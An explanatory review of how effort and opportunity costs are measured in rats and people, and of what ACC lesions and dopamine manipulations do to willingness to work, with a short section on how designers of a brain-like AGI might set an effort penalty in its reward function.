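# Effort costs in the anterior cingulate cortex and dopamine system, and whether they could limit how hard and how long a brain-like AI works

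## What are effort and opportunity costs, and how are they measured?

An effort cost is the amount by which the work an action requires lowers its value to the agent. A hungry rat will climb a wall for extra food, but not if the wall is too high or the extra food too little, and people make similar choices when they can earn money by squeezing a handgrip. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how animals weigh effort against reward and which parts of the brain they need to do so. Much of this work concerns the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. An AI built on the brain's principles might also weigh effort against reward, and its designers might want to influence how hard and how long it works.

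Work usually takes time, so it also has an opportunity cost, which is the value of what the agent could have gained by spending that time on something else. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* (Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues, 2026) separates effort costs from opportunity costs with the example of a diner who can walk 15 minutes up a steep hill to a delicious lunch, or 15 minutes along a flat road to an average lunch at the same price. Both walks take the same time, so their opportunity costs are equal and only the effort costs differ. If the flat road took 40 minutes, it would still be the easier walk but would have a higher opportunity cost. In one theory, the average reward rate, meaning the reward an agent receives per unit of time over the long run, sets the opportunity cost of time. A rat that usually earns six pellets a minute gives up about three by spending half a minute on something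 unrewarded.

Recording only an agent's choices would miss its vigor and persistence. Vigor is how fast or forcefully an agent acts; Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, use the word for the strength or rate of responding. Persistence is how long an agent keeps pursuing a goal it has started on, despite cost or lack of progress. Salamone and Correa (2023), in *The Neurobiology of Activational Aspects of Motivation*, count both among the aspects of motivation, along with the direction behavior takes and whether it starts at all. Choice, vigor and persistence can vary separately. A rat can choose the route with the wall but climb it slowly, or press a lever rapidly for two minutes and then quit.

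### Tasks for rats

An effort-based choice task offers a larger or better reward for more work and a smaller or poorer one for less. The best-known version uses a T-shaped maze with a barrier in one arm. *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats* (Croxson, Walton and colleagues, 2014) describes a maze with a start arm and two goal arms, each 60 centimeters long. For any given rat, one goal arm always held four food pellets and the other always held two. The experimenters kept the rats at 85 percent of their free-feeding weight and first sent each one down both arms in turn to learn what they held. The rat then chose freely between the arms, with no barrier in either. Once it favored the four-pellet arm, the experimenters put a wire-mesh wedge there. The rat had to climb the wedge's vertical side and then walk down its slope. The experimenters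 raised the wedge in stages from 15 centimeters to 30. During testing, each rat made ten free choices a day, and its score was the share of choices for the barrier arm.

A low score could mean that the rat finds the climb too much effort, but it could also mean that the rat no longer cares about food, has forgotten which arm holds more, or cannot climb. The standard control is to put identical barriers in both arms. The rat then has to climb either way, so if it chooses the four pellets, it can evidently tell four from two, remember where they are and get over a barrier. In *The role of rat medial frontal cortex in effort-based decision making* (2002), rats that had stopped choosing the four-pellet arm after frontal damage chose it again when both arms had barriers. Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018) describe two further checks in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*.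 Removing the barrier tests whether the rat still prefers more food to less, and leaving the easy arm empty tests whether it will climb when it has no other way to get food.

These controls rule out inability better than they rule out discomfort. Croxson and colleagues used 20-centimeter barriers in the double-barrier test and 30-centimeter barriers in the main one, so a rat could pass without being able to climb the higher barrier. A rat whose sore paws made climbing unpleasant but not impossible would also take the four pellets if both routes hurt equally. Chen and Johnston (2026), in *Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats*, had to account for discomfort because chemotherapy can damage nerves. They laid a flat strip with the barrier's texture in the easy arm so that neither route felt better underfoot.

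Their experiment also shows that measures of motivation can disagree. Twelve rats received the drug doxorubicin once a week for four weeks, and twelve received an inactive injection. The treated rats ran less on an exercise wheel the day after the second, third and fourth injections, yet they chose the barrier arm more than 80 percent of the time, as the untreated rats did. However, the maze tests came six days after each injection, when running had also recovered, which weakens the contrast. The final test provides stronger evidence. Each time a rat chose the barrier arm, the experimenters took one piece of cereal off its next reward there, from four pieces down to one, and counted how many times it climbed before it switched. Treated rats persisted longer as the reward shrank, although the two groups had made the same choices when it was fixed. Chen and Johnston suspect that the cause was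 inflexible behavior or poor working memory rather than greater keenness, but the number of climbs alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In the lever-pressing task, a rat can press a lever for a food it prefers or eat ordinary laboratory chow that is freely available. Five presses typically earn one pellet of the preferred food. A trained rat gets most of its food by pressing and eats only a little chow. The experimenter records how much of each food the rat eats, because its chow intake helps explain a fall in pressing. A rat that has lost its appetite should press less and eat no more chow than before, whereas one that has become less willing to work should press less and eat more chow. Salamone and colleagues report the first pattern after feeding rats in advance or giving them appetite suppressants, and the second after giving them drugs that block dopamine. They also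 offered both foods without requiring any work, to check that the drugs had not changed which one the rats preferred.

Motor weakness is harder to rule out here, because a rat that could not press the lever would also end up eating the chow. One way to test for it is to reward every press. Salamone and Correa cite rats with depleted dopamine whose pressing fell substantially when each pellet required many presses but hardly changed when every press was rewarded, so they could still work the lever.

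A progressive ratio schedule increases the number of lever presses required after each reward, or every few rewards, until the animal more or less stops responding. Researchers call this the break point and have often read it as a measure of how rewarding the food is. Salamone and colleagues object that mounting the lever higher lowers the break point without changing the food. They prefer to treat the break point as a measure of how much work an animal will do for a given reward. Of the rodent tasks, this one comes closest to measuring persistence.

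Even so, the point at which a rat quits depends on what else it could be doing. In the version with free chow, the lever stops delivering pellets once the rat has gone two minutes without earning one, and the rat's score is the highest ratio it has completed. When Salamone's group added chow to the chambers of eight rats that had learned the schedule without it, the rats pressed less. The chow made the alternative more valuable without making the lever any stiffer, so it raised the opportunity cost of pressing, not the effort cost.

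Time also affects these tasks because twenty presses take longer than one. To separate work from waiting, some experimenters start with a schedule that rewards the first press after an interval, such as a minute, and then require five or ten additional presses, which adds work but barely changes the wait. Salamone and Correa use such comparisons to argue that dopamine depletion makes rats sensitive to the number of presses, beyond the time those presses take.

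### Tasks for people

Human versions replace the wall with a handgrip or a button. People differ in strength, so the experimenter first measures each participant's maximum. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, Pisauro, Pollicino and colleagues (2026) asked participants to squeeze as hard as they could three times. On the later attempts, they showed participants a target line slightly above their previous best. They then set four effort levels at 20, 35, 50 and 70 percent of that maximum. To succeed, a participant had to hold the required force for one second out of three. In an online version, the levels ranged from 50 to 95 percent of each person's maximum number of button clicks.

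In the basic task, each participant made 30 choices between options that paid one to ten credits. In the grip version, participants had to squeeze for only a fifth of their choices, which limited fatigue. Scaling the effort levels to each person's maximum keeps weak participants from looking unmotivated, provided everyone tries hard during calibration, because anyone who holds back then gets lighter targets afterwards.

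*Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort* fixed every squeeze at 12 seconds, so harder options took no longer than easy ones. *Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy* measured vigor with a task in which participants saw a £1 or 10 pence coin and won a share of it that depended on how hard they squeezed.

### Putting a number on effort

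A single choice shows which option an agent prefers but not by how much. Researchers therefore fit a formula to many choices. Effort discounting is the fall in a reward's subjective value as the required effort rises, and a common formula for physical effort is

value = R − kE²

where R is the reward, E is the effort and k is the steepness of the discounting. Because the formula squares effort, each further unit costs more than the one before. The first unit takes k off the value, the second takes off another 3k and the third another 5k.

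Suppose the low option offers a reward of 2 for an effort of 1, and the high option a reward of 4 for an effort of 3. The low option is then worth 2 − k and the high option 4 − 9k.

| k | Value of low option | Value of high option | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 | High |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | Neither |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | Low |

An effort cost of this sort makes additional work less attractive without forbidding any amount of it. The agent with k = 0.3 turns down the high option at a reward of 4 but accepts it at 5, where it is worth 2.3. People are less consistent, so Pisauro and colleagues add a second parameter for randomness in choice. The wider the gap between the two options' values, the more reliably a person picks the higher-valued one.

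Squaring the effort is a modeling decision. *Heightened effort discounting is a common feature of both apathy and fatigue* compares the parabolic formula with a linear one, R − kE, and a hyperbolic one, R/(1 + kE). In the hyperbolic formula, an extra unit of effort lowers the reward's value most when the agent is doing very little, whereas in the parabolic formula it does so most when the agent is already working hard, which seems closer to what climbing or squeezing is like. *Effort and time costs influence motivational asymmetries in self-benefitting vs pro-environmental decisions* reports that people discounted rewards parabolically for physical effort but hyperbolically for delay. If that holds generally, effort discounting is not just a form of delay discounting.

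The size of k depends on the units. Measuring effort as a fraction of maximum force gives a different k from numbering the levels one to four, even if the participants are equally averse to effort. k also depends on the situation. After the basic task, Pisauro and colleagues gave the same participants eight trials to fill a progress bar. Harder squeezes filled it faster but earned fewer coins, and anyone who missed the goal lost all the coins from that round. Participants who had shown a positive k in the basic task behaved in this one as if k were close to zero.

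Squeezing could still have had an effort cost. The formula contains only R and kE², with no term for progress, so whatever the participants gained by advancing toward the goal would offset that cost and lower the fitted k. In a further experiment, people could advance without exerting themselves, and they responded to the deadline in a similar way, which suggests that they valued progress. A low k can mean that the agent has a low effort cost, or that effort brings a benefit the formula leaves out.

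### The brain, and machines that resemble it

Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, send fibers to the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of a deep structure called the striatum. They signal through brief bursts and dips (phasic dopamine) and through a slowly changing background level (tonic dopamine). The ACC also projects to the accumbens. *Training Willpower* describes a scheme for rodents in which the ACC combines information about expected reward and cost, and the accumbens turns the result into action. Damage to the ACC, or loss of dopamine in the accumbens, can make rats choose options that take less work. Anatomical labels vary between laboratories. Pisauro and colleagues use the name midcingulate cortex for tissue that others call dorsal ACC. The frontal lesions that Croxson and colleagues made also included areas next to the ACC.

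Brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical machine that has the full range of human intellectual abilities and uses learning and motivation algorithms similar to the brain's. With such a machine in mind, Steven Byrnes (2026) divides the brain into two parts in *Two subsystems*. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, includes the cortex and the striatum and starts life with no useful content. The Steering Subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains what the genes have wired in and sends the reward signals that the Learning Subsystem learns from. On this account, a squirrel's cortex learns squirrel behavior largely because its brainstem rewards things like burying nuts. The division is contested, and Byrnes himself thinks most evolutionary psychologists would deny that the cortex starts out so empty.

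Programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write the steering part themselves. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes this part as a "reward function slot" in the source code that they could fill with anything they liked. They could include a penalty for effort, and a large enough penalty might make the machine drop a goal that it would pursue if the penalty were smaller. But the ACC and the nucleus accumbens, which seem to do much of the weighing of effort in animals, both belong to what Byrnes classes as the learning part, so the designers would set the penalty and the machine would learn from experience how to act on it.

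## What does damage to the anterior cingulate cortex do to willingness to work?

Rats that have learned to climb a barrier for extra food usually stop climbing it after losing the ACC, although they can still climb and still prefer more food to less. Experimenters destroy the ACC by injecting a toxin that kills the nerve cells around the needle. They compare these rats with sham-operated ones, whose skulls they open without injecting the toxin, because surgery and a week or two away from the maze could by themselves change a rat's choices.

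### Rats in the barrier maze

In *The role of rat medial frontal cortex in effort-based decision making*, the lesions covered the whole medial frontal cortex, which includes the ACC and the neighboring prelimbic and infralimbic areas. Before surgery, the rats climbed for the larger reward on almost every trial, but afterwards they almost always took the smaller, easier reward. They could still manage the full climb, because they passed the control test with two barriers, both of which were 30 centimeters high according to Croxson and colleagues. When the experimenters then removed the barrier from the easy arm, the rats returned to that arm, so they had not simply relearned a habit of turning toward the larger reward.

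The rats also went back to climbing when the barrier was lowered or the difference in food was increased. They were therefore still weighing effort against food, but they needed more food for the same effort. Suppose an intact rat treats the climb as a cost of 1.5 pellets. It climbs if doing so earns two extra pellets. If the lesion raises the cost to 2.5 pellets, the rat takes the easy arm nearly every time, but it would still climb for three extra pellets. A moderate increase in the cost can thus reverse almost every choice. The rat would make the same choices if the cost stayed at 1.5 but the lesion made each pellet worth only 60 percent as much to it. Two extra pellets would then be worth 1.2, which is less than the cost of the climb, and three would be worth 1.8, which is more. These choices alone cannot show whether the lesion raises the cost of work or lowers the value of the reward.

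The same laboratory then damaged parts of the region separately. Rats that lost only the ACC switched to the easy arm on nearly every trial, while rats that lost only the prelimbic and infralimbic areas kept climbing the 30-centimeter barrier, as the control rats did. On a memory task, the rats with prelimbic and infralimbic damage had trouble learning the rule, but the rats without an ACC did about as well as the controls, so ACC damage had not made them worse at all demanding tasks. The neighboring areas may still contribute to willingness to work, since Croxson and colleagues note that destroying the whole medial frontal cortex changes choices more, and for longer, than destroying the ACC alone.

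Holec, Pirot and Euston (2014), in *Not all effort is equal*, trained rats to climb a 35.6-centimeter ramp for about 12 times as much chocolate-flavored drink as the other arm held. On the last day of training, the nine rats that later received ACC lesions climbed on 86 percent of trials. On the first test day after surgery, they climbed on 24 percent, compared with 82 percent for eight sham-operated rats. This drop, despite the much larger reward for climbing, is somewhat at odds with the earlier finding that more food restores climbing, although this ramp was also higher.

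Their control test also gave a less clear result. With ramps in both arms, the lesioned rats chose the larger reward more often than before, but still less often than the sham-operated rats. Holec and colleagues suspect habit, since the lesioned rats had by then spent three days going mostly to the easy arm. Even so, the basic switch to the easier option is well established. Schweimer and Hauber tested it with a choice between four pellets and two in *Involvement of the rat anterior cingulate cortex in control of instrumental responses*, and Holec and colleagues count many replications and one contrary result, in mice.

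The barrier results seem to concern effort costs and not the opportunity cost of the extra seconds that climbing takes. Rudebeck and colleagues tested this in 2006 by comparing effort with delay. Holec and colleagues summarize that experiment and related ones as showing that rats do not need the ACC to wait for a delayed reward, but do need other areas, including the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies on the underside of the frontal lobes. The review *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* describes a double dissociation, in which the ACC matters for effort and the orbitofrontal cortex for delay.

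Willingness to work also appears to depend on the ACC's connection to the accumbens. Hauber and Sommer (2009) damaged the ACC in one hemisphere and the accumbens in the other. The two regions connect mainly within a hemisphere, so this largely cut off each rat's intact ACC from its intact accumbens. These rats climbed less. Rats with both lesions in the same hemisphere still had a connected pair on the other side, and they chose normally. Both groups had lost the same amount of tissue, so the broken connection probably caused the difference.

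Croxson and colleagues describe that experiment but could not use the same logic in their own, because damage to the medial frontal cortex on one side was enough to change choices. Nine rats with such damage chose the barrier arm on about 30 percent of trials, while nine sham-operated rats chose it on more than half. Croxson and colleagues think their result differed from Hauber and Sommer's because their lesions were larger, whereas Hauber and Sommer had confined theirs to the ACC.

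The side of the damage also mattered. When Croxson and colleagues pooled 30 rats with one-sided frontal lesions, rats whose barrier arm was on the same side as the lesion chose the two arms about equally often, while those whose barrier arm was on the opposite side strongly preferred the easy arm. Croxson and colleagues suggest that the cortex in each hemisphere mainly represents the benefits of actions toward the opposite side of space, so a rat with damage on the left partly neglects the food behind a barrier on the right. A general loss of drive would have affected both groups alike. Two further tests of turning found that these rats did not tend to veer to one side.

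In *The mesocortical dopamine projection to anterior cingulate cortex*, Walton, Croxson and colleagues cut off the ACC's dopamine rather than destroying its cells, and found that choices in the barrier maze did not change.

### Other kinds of work

If the ACC weighed every kind of effort, damage to it should also affect rats that press levers or lift weights. In *Comparing the role of the anterior cingulate cortex*, Walton, Groves and colleagues gave rats a choice between a long run of lever presses for four pellets and a shorter run for two. All the rats preferred the four pellets at first, but ACC lesions shifted their choices toward the two. The lesioned rats pressed as fast as before, and the time a rat took to finish its presses did not predict its choices, so neither weakness nor slowness explains the shift.

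The same experiment included rats that had lost dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Walton and colleagues expected these rats to avoid the long run as well, but their choices did not change. The rats were slower to start responding on each trial, and they hoarded less food in a separate foraging test. The ACC lesions, by contrast, had changed the rats' choices but not how fast they pressed. This division is less clear because a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor throughout the body also shifted choices toward the two pellets. Walton and colleagues limit their conclusion to the particular dopamine lesion they made.

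On a progressive ratio schedule, however, Schweimer and Hauber found the same break point in rats with ACC lesions as in normal rats. In *Chemogenetic Modulation and Single-Photon Calcium Imaging in Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Hart, Blair and colleagues (2020) used engineered receptors, switched on by a drug, to inhibit or excite ACC neurons while rats worked for sugar pellets on this type of schedule. The rats pressed less when ordinary chow was also freely available, but as much as usual when pressing was the only way to get food. This could explain Schweimer and Hauber's result if their rats had no other food available.

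Hart and colleagues also found that exciting the ACC reduced pressing, just as inhibiting it did, so more ACC activity evidently does not make a rat work harder. Pressing may depend on the neurons firing in the right pattern at the right time, which either treatment could disrupt.

Experiments with weights gave less support to the idea that the ACC has a general role in decisions about effort. Holec and colleagues built a maze with a lever at the end of each arm and attached a weight to the lever that delivered more drink. When the weight was 20 percent of a rat's body weight, ten rats with ACC lesions did not differ reliably from nine sham-operated rats on the first test day. Nearly all the rats chose the heavy lever nearly all the time, so this test could hardly have shown a difference. The experimenters then doubled the weight for a new group of rats. Some lesioned rats avoided the heavy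 lever while others behaved like the controls, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Rats that had never lifted weights before surgery, tested with a weight that increased during the session, did not differ either. Holec and colleagues conclude that a rat does not need its ACC to decide about lifting weights, although the mixed behavior with the doubled weight leaves room for a small effect.

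They also tested what they call courage. Rats chose between a larger reward across an exposed wire-mesh bridge and a smaller one in an arm with high walls. Rats with and without an ACC were equally inclined to enter the exposed arm. The sham-operated rats improved over time and the lesioned rats did not, which could reflect poorer learning as easily as less courage.

Hu, van Wingerden and colleagues, in *Anterior Cingulate Cortex Lesions Abolish Budget Effects on Effort-Based Decision-Making*, borrowed a method from economics. Their rats bought chocolate or vanilla milk by poking their noses into a hole. At first, each serving cost two pokes, and a rat had a budget of 80 pokes per session. The experimenters then raised the price of chocolate to four pokes and cut the price of vanilla to one. Take a rat that had been buying 30 servings of chocolate and 10 of vanilla. At the new prices, the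 same purchases would cost

30 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 130 pokes

In one condition, the experimenters raised each rat's budget enough for it to get the same rewards as before, which for this rat took 130 pokes. In the other, they kept this rat's budget at 80 pokes, so it could no longer get all of those rewards.

The final analysis covered 12 rats with ACC lesions and 9 sham-operated rats. With the larger budget, both groups adjusted their purchases to the new prices. When the budget stayed at 80, the sham-operated rats adjusted more, but the lesioned rats did not. The lesioned rats could evidently tell that chocolate now required more work per serving, but they did not take account of how much their total budget would buy. Every trial lasted 32 seconds, so higher prices did not make trials longer. However, one poke takes only a tenth of a second, and a rat that still notices the difference between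 one poke and four might misjudge the effort of a steep climb.

### Between choosing and doing

Holec and colleagues noticed that rats without an ACC often turned into the ramp arm of the maze, put their paws on the ramp and then backed away. Using video of the first test day, they counted turns and climbs separately. In the first ten trials, the lesioned rats turned into the ramp arm 71 percent of the time but climbed only 7 percent of the time, compared with 89 and 83 percent for the sham-operated rats. Later in the session, the lesioned rats increasingly went straight to the easy arm.

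Holec and colleagues conclude that a rat can choose a course of action without its ACC but needs it to keep going when something gets in the way. However, the rats may have turned toward the larger reward out of habit and considered the climb only once they reached the ramp. They had not met the ramp since before their surgery, and each session began with four trials without it. In that case, they did decide against the climb, but at the foot of the ramp rather than at the junction.

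In another test of these rats, the experimenters raised the ramp every ten trials, from zero to 50.8 centimeters within one session. The rats with ACC lesions climbed somewhat less overall than the sham-operated rats, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, but their climbing declined no more steeply as the ramp rose. This suggests that the lesions did not steepen effort discounting, although a test with 17 animals could have missed a modest difference.

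A lesion is permanent, so it cannot show when an animal needs the ACC. González, Malvaez and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Stay-on-Goal Mechanism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, silenced the region briefly instead. They gave ACC neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a green laser could switch them off. Eleven rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets on a progressive ratio schedule. The laser turned on when a pellet arrived and turned off after two seconds, or sooner if the rat collected the pellet or pressed the lever. The experimenters chose this moment because they had previously recorded a burst of ACC activity when rats collected a preferred reward.

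Silencing the ACC in this way reduced pressing and lowered break points. The rats still collected their pellets as promptly as before, which suggests they wanted the food just as much. The laser was off during the presses, so it must have made the rats less ready to begin or continue the next run.

In a separate task, González and colleagues silenced the ACC during a 30-second sound that always preceded a pellet. The rats looked for the pellet less, even though they had no work to do during the sound. González and colleagues take the two results as evidence that the ACC keeps an animal directed at a reward that is valuable and certain. The results could also mean that the rats expected the next reward less strongly. The fact that the rats collected pellets promptly does not rule this out, because a rat can want a pellet that has arrived and only weakly expect the next one.

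Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct roles of anterior cingulate and subcortical regions*, separated evaluating effort from preparing for it. They scanned the brains of 41 people during a mental task. On each trial, a colored thermometer showed whether the reward would be high or low and the task easy or hard. Participants then saw a message to get ready, followed by five quick problems. They had to count the words on the screen while ignoring their meaning, which is easy if the word "three" appears three times and harder if it appears twice.

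While participants looked at the thermometer, brain regions that usually track value responded to high rewards and low effort. ACC activity rose later, during preparation, on hard trials with high rewards. Kukkonen and colleagues infer that the ACC combines effort and reward to prepare for work, not to judge whether the work is worth doing. But participants couldn't refuse any trial, so they never had to make that judgment, and the ACC might have behaved differently if they had.

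In another imaging experiment, people did choose. *A neurometabolic mechanism involving dmPFC/dACC lactate in physical effort-based decision-making* reports that activity in the dorsal ACC and adjoining cortex at the time of choice rose with the effort of the chosen option, in an analysis that accounted separately for how much the option was worth to the person and how long the decision took. The result fits the researchers' prediction of a signal that energizes behavior. It is also compatible with Kukkonen and colleagues' finding, because someone who has just chosen a hard task may already be getting ready for it.

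Damage in people can have much broader effects than an aversion to climbing. *From movement to motivation*, a review about exercise and depression, links lesions of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the dorsal ACC, to inertia and apathy. An extreme case is akinetic mutism, which can follow damage to the ACC on both sides. The person is awake and physically able to move but hardly moves or speaks. Strokes and tumors rarely damage only one region, so these cases show the ACC's contribution less clearly than the rat experiments do. A rat without an ACC still runs the maze and eats the easy reward, while a person with akinetic mutism may not do even easy things.

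Parvizi and colleagues (2013) electrically stimulated the anterior midcingulate cortex, or dorsal ACC. According to *From movement to motivation*, this gives people a feeling of imminent challenge. Stimulation is stronger evidence than a scan because it shows that changing activity in this region can change experience. But a feeling of challenge is not a measure of how long someone will work or how much reward they will require.

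### Three explanations of what the ACC does

The simplest explanation is that the ACC stores how much effort each action takes. Recordings and scans give this some support. Holec and colleagues cite recordings in monkeys in which dorsal ACC neurons responded to both reward and expected effort, although later work suggests that this may depend on how the monkeys were trained. Kukkonen and colleagues cite a combined analysis of human scans in which ACC activity increased with the effort a task demanded, while activity in a different frontal region tracked the value of the reward after subtracting the effort.

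The lesion results fit this explanation poorly. A rat that had lost its record of effort costs should act as if the climb were free and choose the larger reward more often, but lesioned rats choose it less often. Lowering the barrier brought them back to climbing, and Hu's lesioned rats responded to the number of pokes, so they must have had some information about effort from elsewhere. This counts against the idea that lesioned rats avoid a climb because they have no information about it and assume the worst. The ACC may well carry information about effort too.

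Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen propose instead that the ACC computes the expected value of control. By control they mean the mental effort of keeping behavior on task when habits or distractions pull it elsewhere. In simplified form, the value of a given amount of control is

expected value of control = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome) − cost of control

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and the probabilities depend on how much control the agent exerts. Suppose that concentrating hard raises someone's chance of earning 10 credits from 50 percent to 80 percent, and that the concentration itself costs the equivalent of 2 credits. It adds 3 credits to the expected reward, so it is worth the cost. If the prize were only 5 credits, it would add 1.5 and would not be. On this theory, the ACC uses such comparisons to set how much control to exert.

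This explains why ACC activity should be greatest when people prepare for tasks that are both hard and highly rewarded, as Kukkonen and colleagues found. It can also explain why damage makes rats choose less work rather than more. If the ACC normally works out that an effort is worth making, a rat without one may not make it. The theory also fits Hart's results, because a rat needs more control to keep pressing when there is chow beside it. Croxson and colleagues similarly suggest that a rat in the maze has to overcome an automatic pull toward food it can get without climbing.

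The abilities that survive the damage are harder for the theory to explain. Rats without a medial frontal cortex still respond sensibly to a lower barrier or a larger reward, so some other part of the brain must be comparing costs with benefits. Rats without an ACC can also wait for a delayed reward, which seems to require control because they have to resist a smaller, immediate one. The theory could allow for both results by giving the ACC only part of the calculation, or by treating waiting as a different kind of control, but it would then predict less about the effects of a lesion.

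Clay Holroyd and colleagues propose that the ACC helps sustain extended behavior. They draw on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose whole sequences of actions as well as single ones. Going to the left arm, climbing the barrier and eating the food could be one sequence. In their account, the ACC selects the sequence based on expected reward and keeps it active until the rat reaches the goal, while the striatum selects the individual movements. *Hierarchical control over effortful behavior by rodent medial frontal cortex* (2014) presents a computational model of this idea, which reproduces results from animals with medial frontal lesions in tasks that involve physical or mental effort.

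This explanation fits the rats that put their paws on the ramp and backed away, because they started the right sequence but didn't finish it. It also fits akinetic mutism, in which people who can move do very little. It fits Hu's budget results too, if rats need the ACC to plan over a whole session and not just one serving at a time. And because the model assigns individual movements to the striatum, ACC damage should not change the speed of lever pressing, and it didn't in the experiment by Walton, Groves and colleagues.

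Waiting is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the ACC sustains the pursuit of a goal, since an animal that holds out for a delayed reward is staying with a goal. Perhaps waiting needs less support from the ACC because it doesn't require a series of actions. Pressing a heavy lever might not depend on the ACC for a similar reason, since one hard press is a short sequence. Neither suggestion has been tested directly. The unchanged break points in Schweimer and Hauber's rats are a more serious problem, because a break point comes close to measuring persistence. Hart's rats also kept pressing as usual with a disrupted ACC, provided they had no free chow. If the ACC does sustain the pursuit of a goal, it may do so mainly when the animal has an easier option.

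## What does raising or lowering dopamine do to willingness to work?

Rats usually settle for food that takes less work when experimenters lower their dopamine or block its effects, and they often work harder when experimenters raise it. Some drugs block the receptors through which neurons detect dopamine, especially the D1 and D2 types. Experimenters can lower dopamine itself with 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that destroys dopamine fibers around the injection site, or with tetrabenazine, which temporarily prevents neurons from storing dopamine. In one experiment that Salamone and Correa cite, 0.75 milligrams of tetrabenazine per kilogram of body weight reduced the dopamine outside cells in the nucleus accumbens by about 75 percent.

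### Less dopamine

All of these methods make rats press a lever less for preferred pellets and eat more of the free chow. In one close analysis, rats on tetrabenazine mainly changed by taking long pauses to eat chow, and they pressed only slightly more slowly within each run of five presses. They spent as much time as before getting and eating food, but less of it at the lever.

Rats with depleted dopamine are sensitive to the number of lever presses required, not just to the time they take (see the first section). Destroying the dopamine fibers in the accumbens reduces pressing even when a pellet requires only 5 or 16 presses, and at 64 or 300 the rat may almost stop. It is less clear that making the lever stiffer has the same effect as requiring more presses. Dopamine loss may therefore make long runs of actions harder to sustain without making every strenuous action less attractive.

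*Dopamine Modulates Effort-Based Decision-Making in Rats* (Bardgett, Depenbrock and colleagues, 2009) measured how far the drugs shift choices in the barrier maze. Nine rats chose between eight pellets behind a 30-centimeter barrier and two pellets in an open arm. Each time a rat climbed the barrier, the experimenters put one fewer pellet behind it on the next trial, and they stopped once the rat chose the open arm. They tested a D1 blocker and the D2 blocker haloperidol in separate experiments, each with its own inactive injection for comparison.

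| Injection | Trials until the rat chose the open arm | Seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| D1 blocker | 0.5 | 83.6 |
| Inactive | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Haloperidol | 1.4 | 20.6 |

The drugs also made the rats much slower, so the rats may have avoided the barrier because they had trouble moving. Bardgett and colleagues point out that a drug acting on a third receptor type, D3, slowed the rats without changing their choices. But even at the higher dose, it only increased their time from 6.8 to 12.3 seconds, a far smaller slowdown than the D1 blocker caused. Other experiments provide stronger evidence against the movement explanation. Rats on twice as much haloperidol still usually chose the larger reward when both arms had barriers. After accumbens depletion, rats regained their speed before they went back to choosing the barrier arm.

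The previous section described one result that does not fit this pattern. Rats without accumbens dopamine kept choosing a long run of presses for four pellets over a shorter run for two. They had no free food beside the lever, so even their easier option required some work. The shift away from work may therefore be stronger when the alternative requires almost none.

### Appetite, pleasure and the price of work

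A rat might stop working for food because the effort cost has risen or because the food is worth less to it. The barrier maze could not distinguish between these explanations for ACC damage, but lever schedules can help to do so for dopamine. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a rat and each press has an effort cost of 0.01. The table shows the pellet's value minus the total effort cost of pressing for it, if the food loses half its value or if the effort cost of each press doubles.

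| | 1 press per pellet | 64 presses per pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Food worth half as much | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Presses cost twice as much | 0.98 | −0.28 |

Devaluing the food reduces lever pressing more when the work is light, while making each press more effortful reduces it more when the work is heavy. Aberman and Salamone found this pattern in 1999, when they compared depleting dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens with feeding the rats beforehand. According to Salamone and Correa, feeding reduced pressing much more than depletion did when one press earned a pellet, but less when a pellet required 64 presses. Dopamine loss thus acted like an increase in the effort of each press, and feeding like a drop in the value of food.

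The animals also do not seem to enjoy food less. Tetrabenazine, at a dose that shifted rats from the lever to the chow, did not change their preference for sweeter solutions or the facial and bodily reactions researchers use to judge how much a rat likes a taste. It also did not reduce how much chocolate they ate in a binge-eating test. Several experiments in people found that dopamine blockers did not prevent euphoria from drugs of abuse.

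The high-effort option doesn't have to lead to food. Given a choice between running in a wheel, which rodents find highly rewarding, and drinking sucrose, mice on tetrabenazine ran less and drank more. If the drug had made rewards less rewarding in general, it should have reduced both. Salamone and Correa conclude that the animals are avoiding the activity, but leave open whether the animals dislike the work more or feel less able to do it. An animal that felt tired might make the same choices as one that judged its strength correctly but disliked the work more.

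*A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* offers a different explanation, in which the values an animal has learned for its actions fade over time. Its model also includes secondary changes that follow depletion, and is meant to explain why rats with depleted accumbens dopamine switch to the easy arm when it contains some food but barely change their choices when there is no barrier. When the easy arm is empty, their preference for the barrier arm weakens only slightly and temporarily. If fading values are the cause, the rats may avoid the barrier because they expect less from climbing it, without assigning a higher effort cost to the climb.

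### More dopamine

Neurons take released dopamine back up through a protein called the dopamine transporter, so drugs that block this protein leave more dopamine outside the cells. Several of these drugs, including methylphenidate and the antidepressant bupropion, restore lever pressing in rats on tetrabenazine. Drugs that mainly block the reuptake of serotonin or norepinephrine do not, which suggests that the rats recover because of the dopamine and not because antidepressants in general make them more active.

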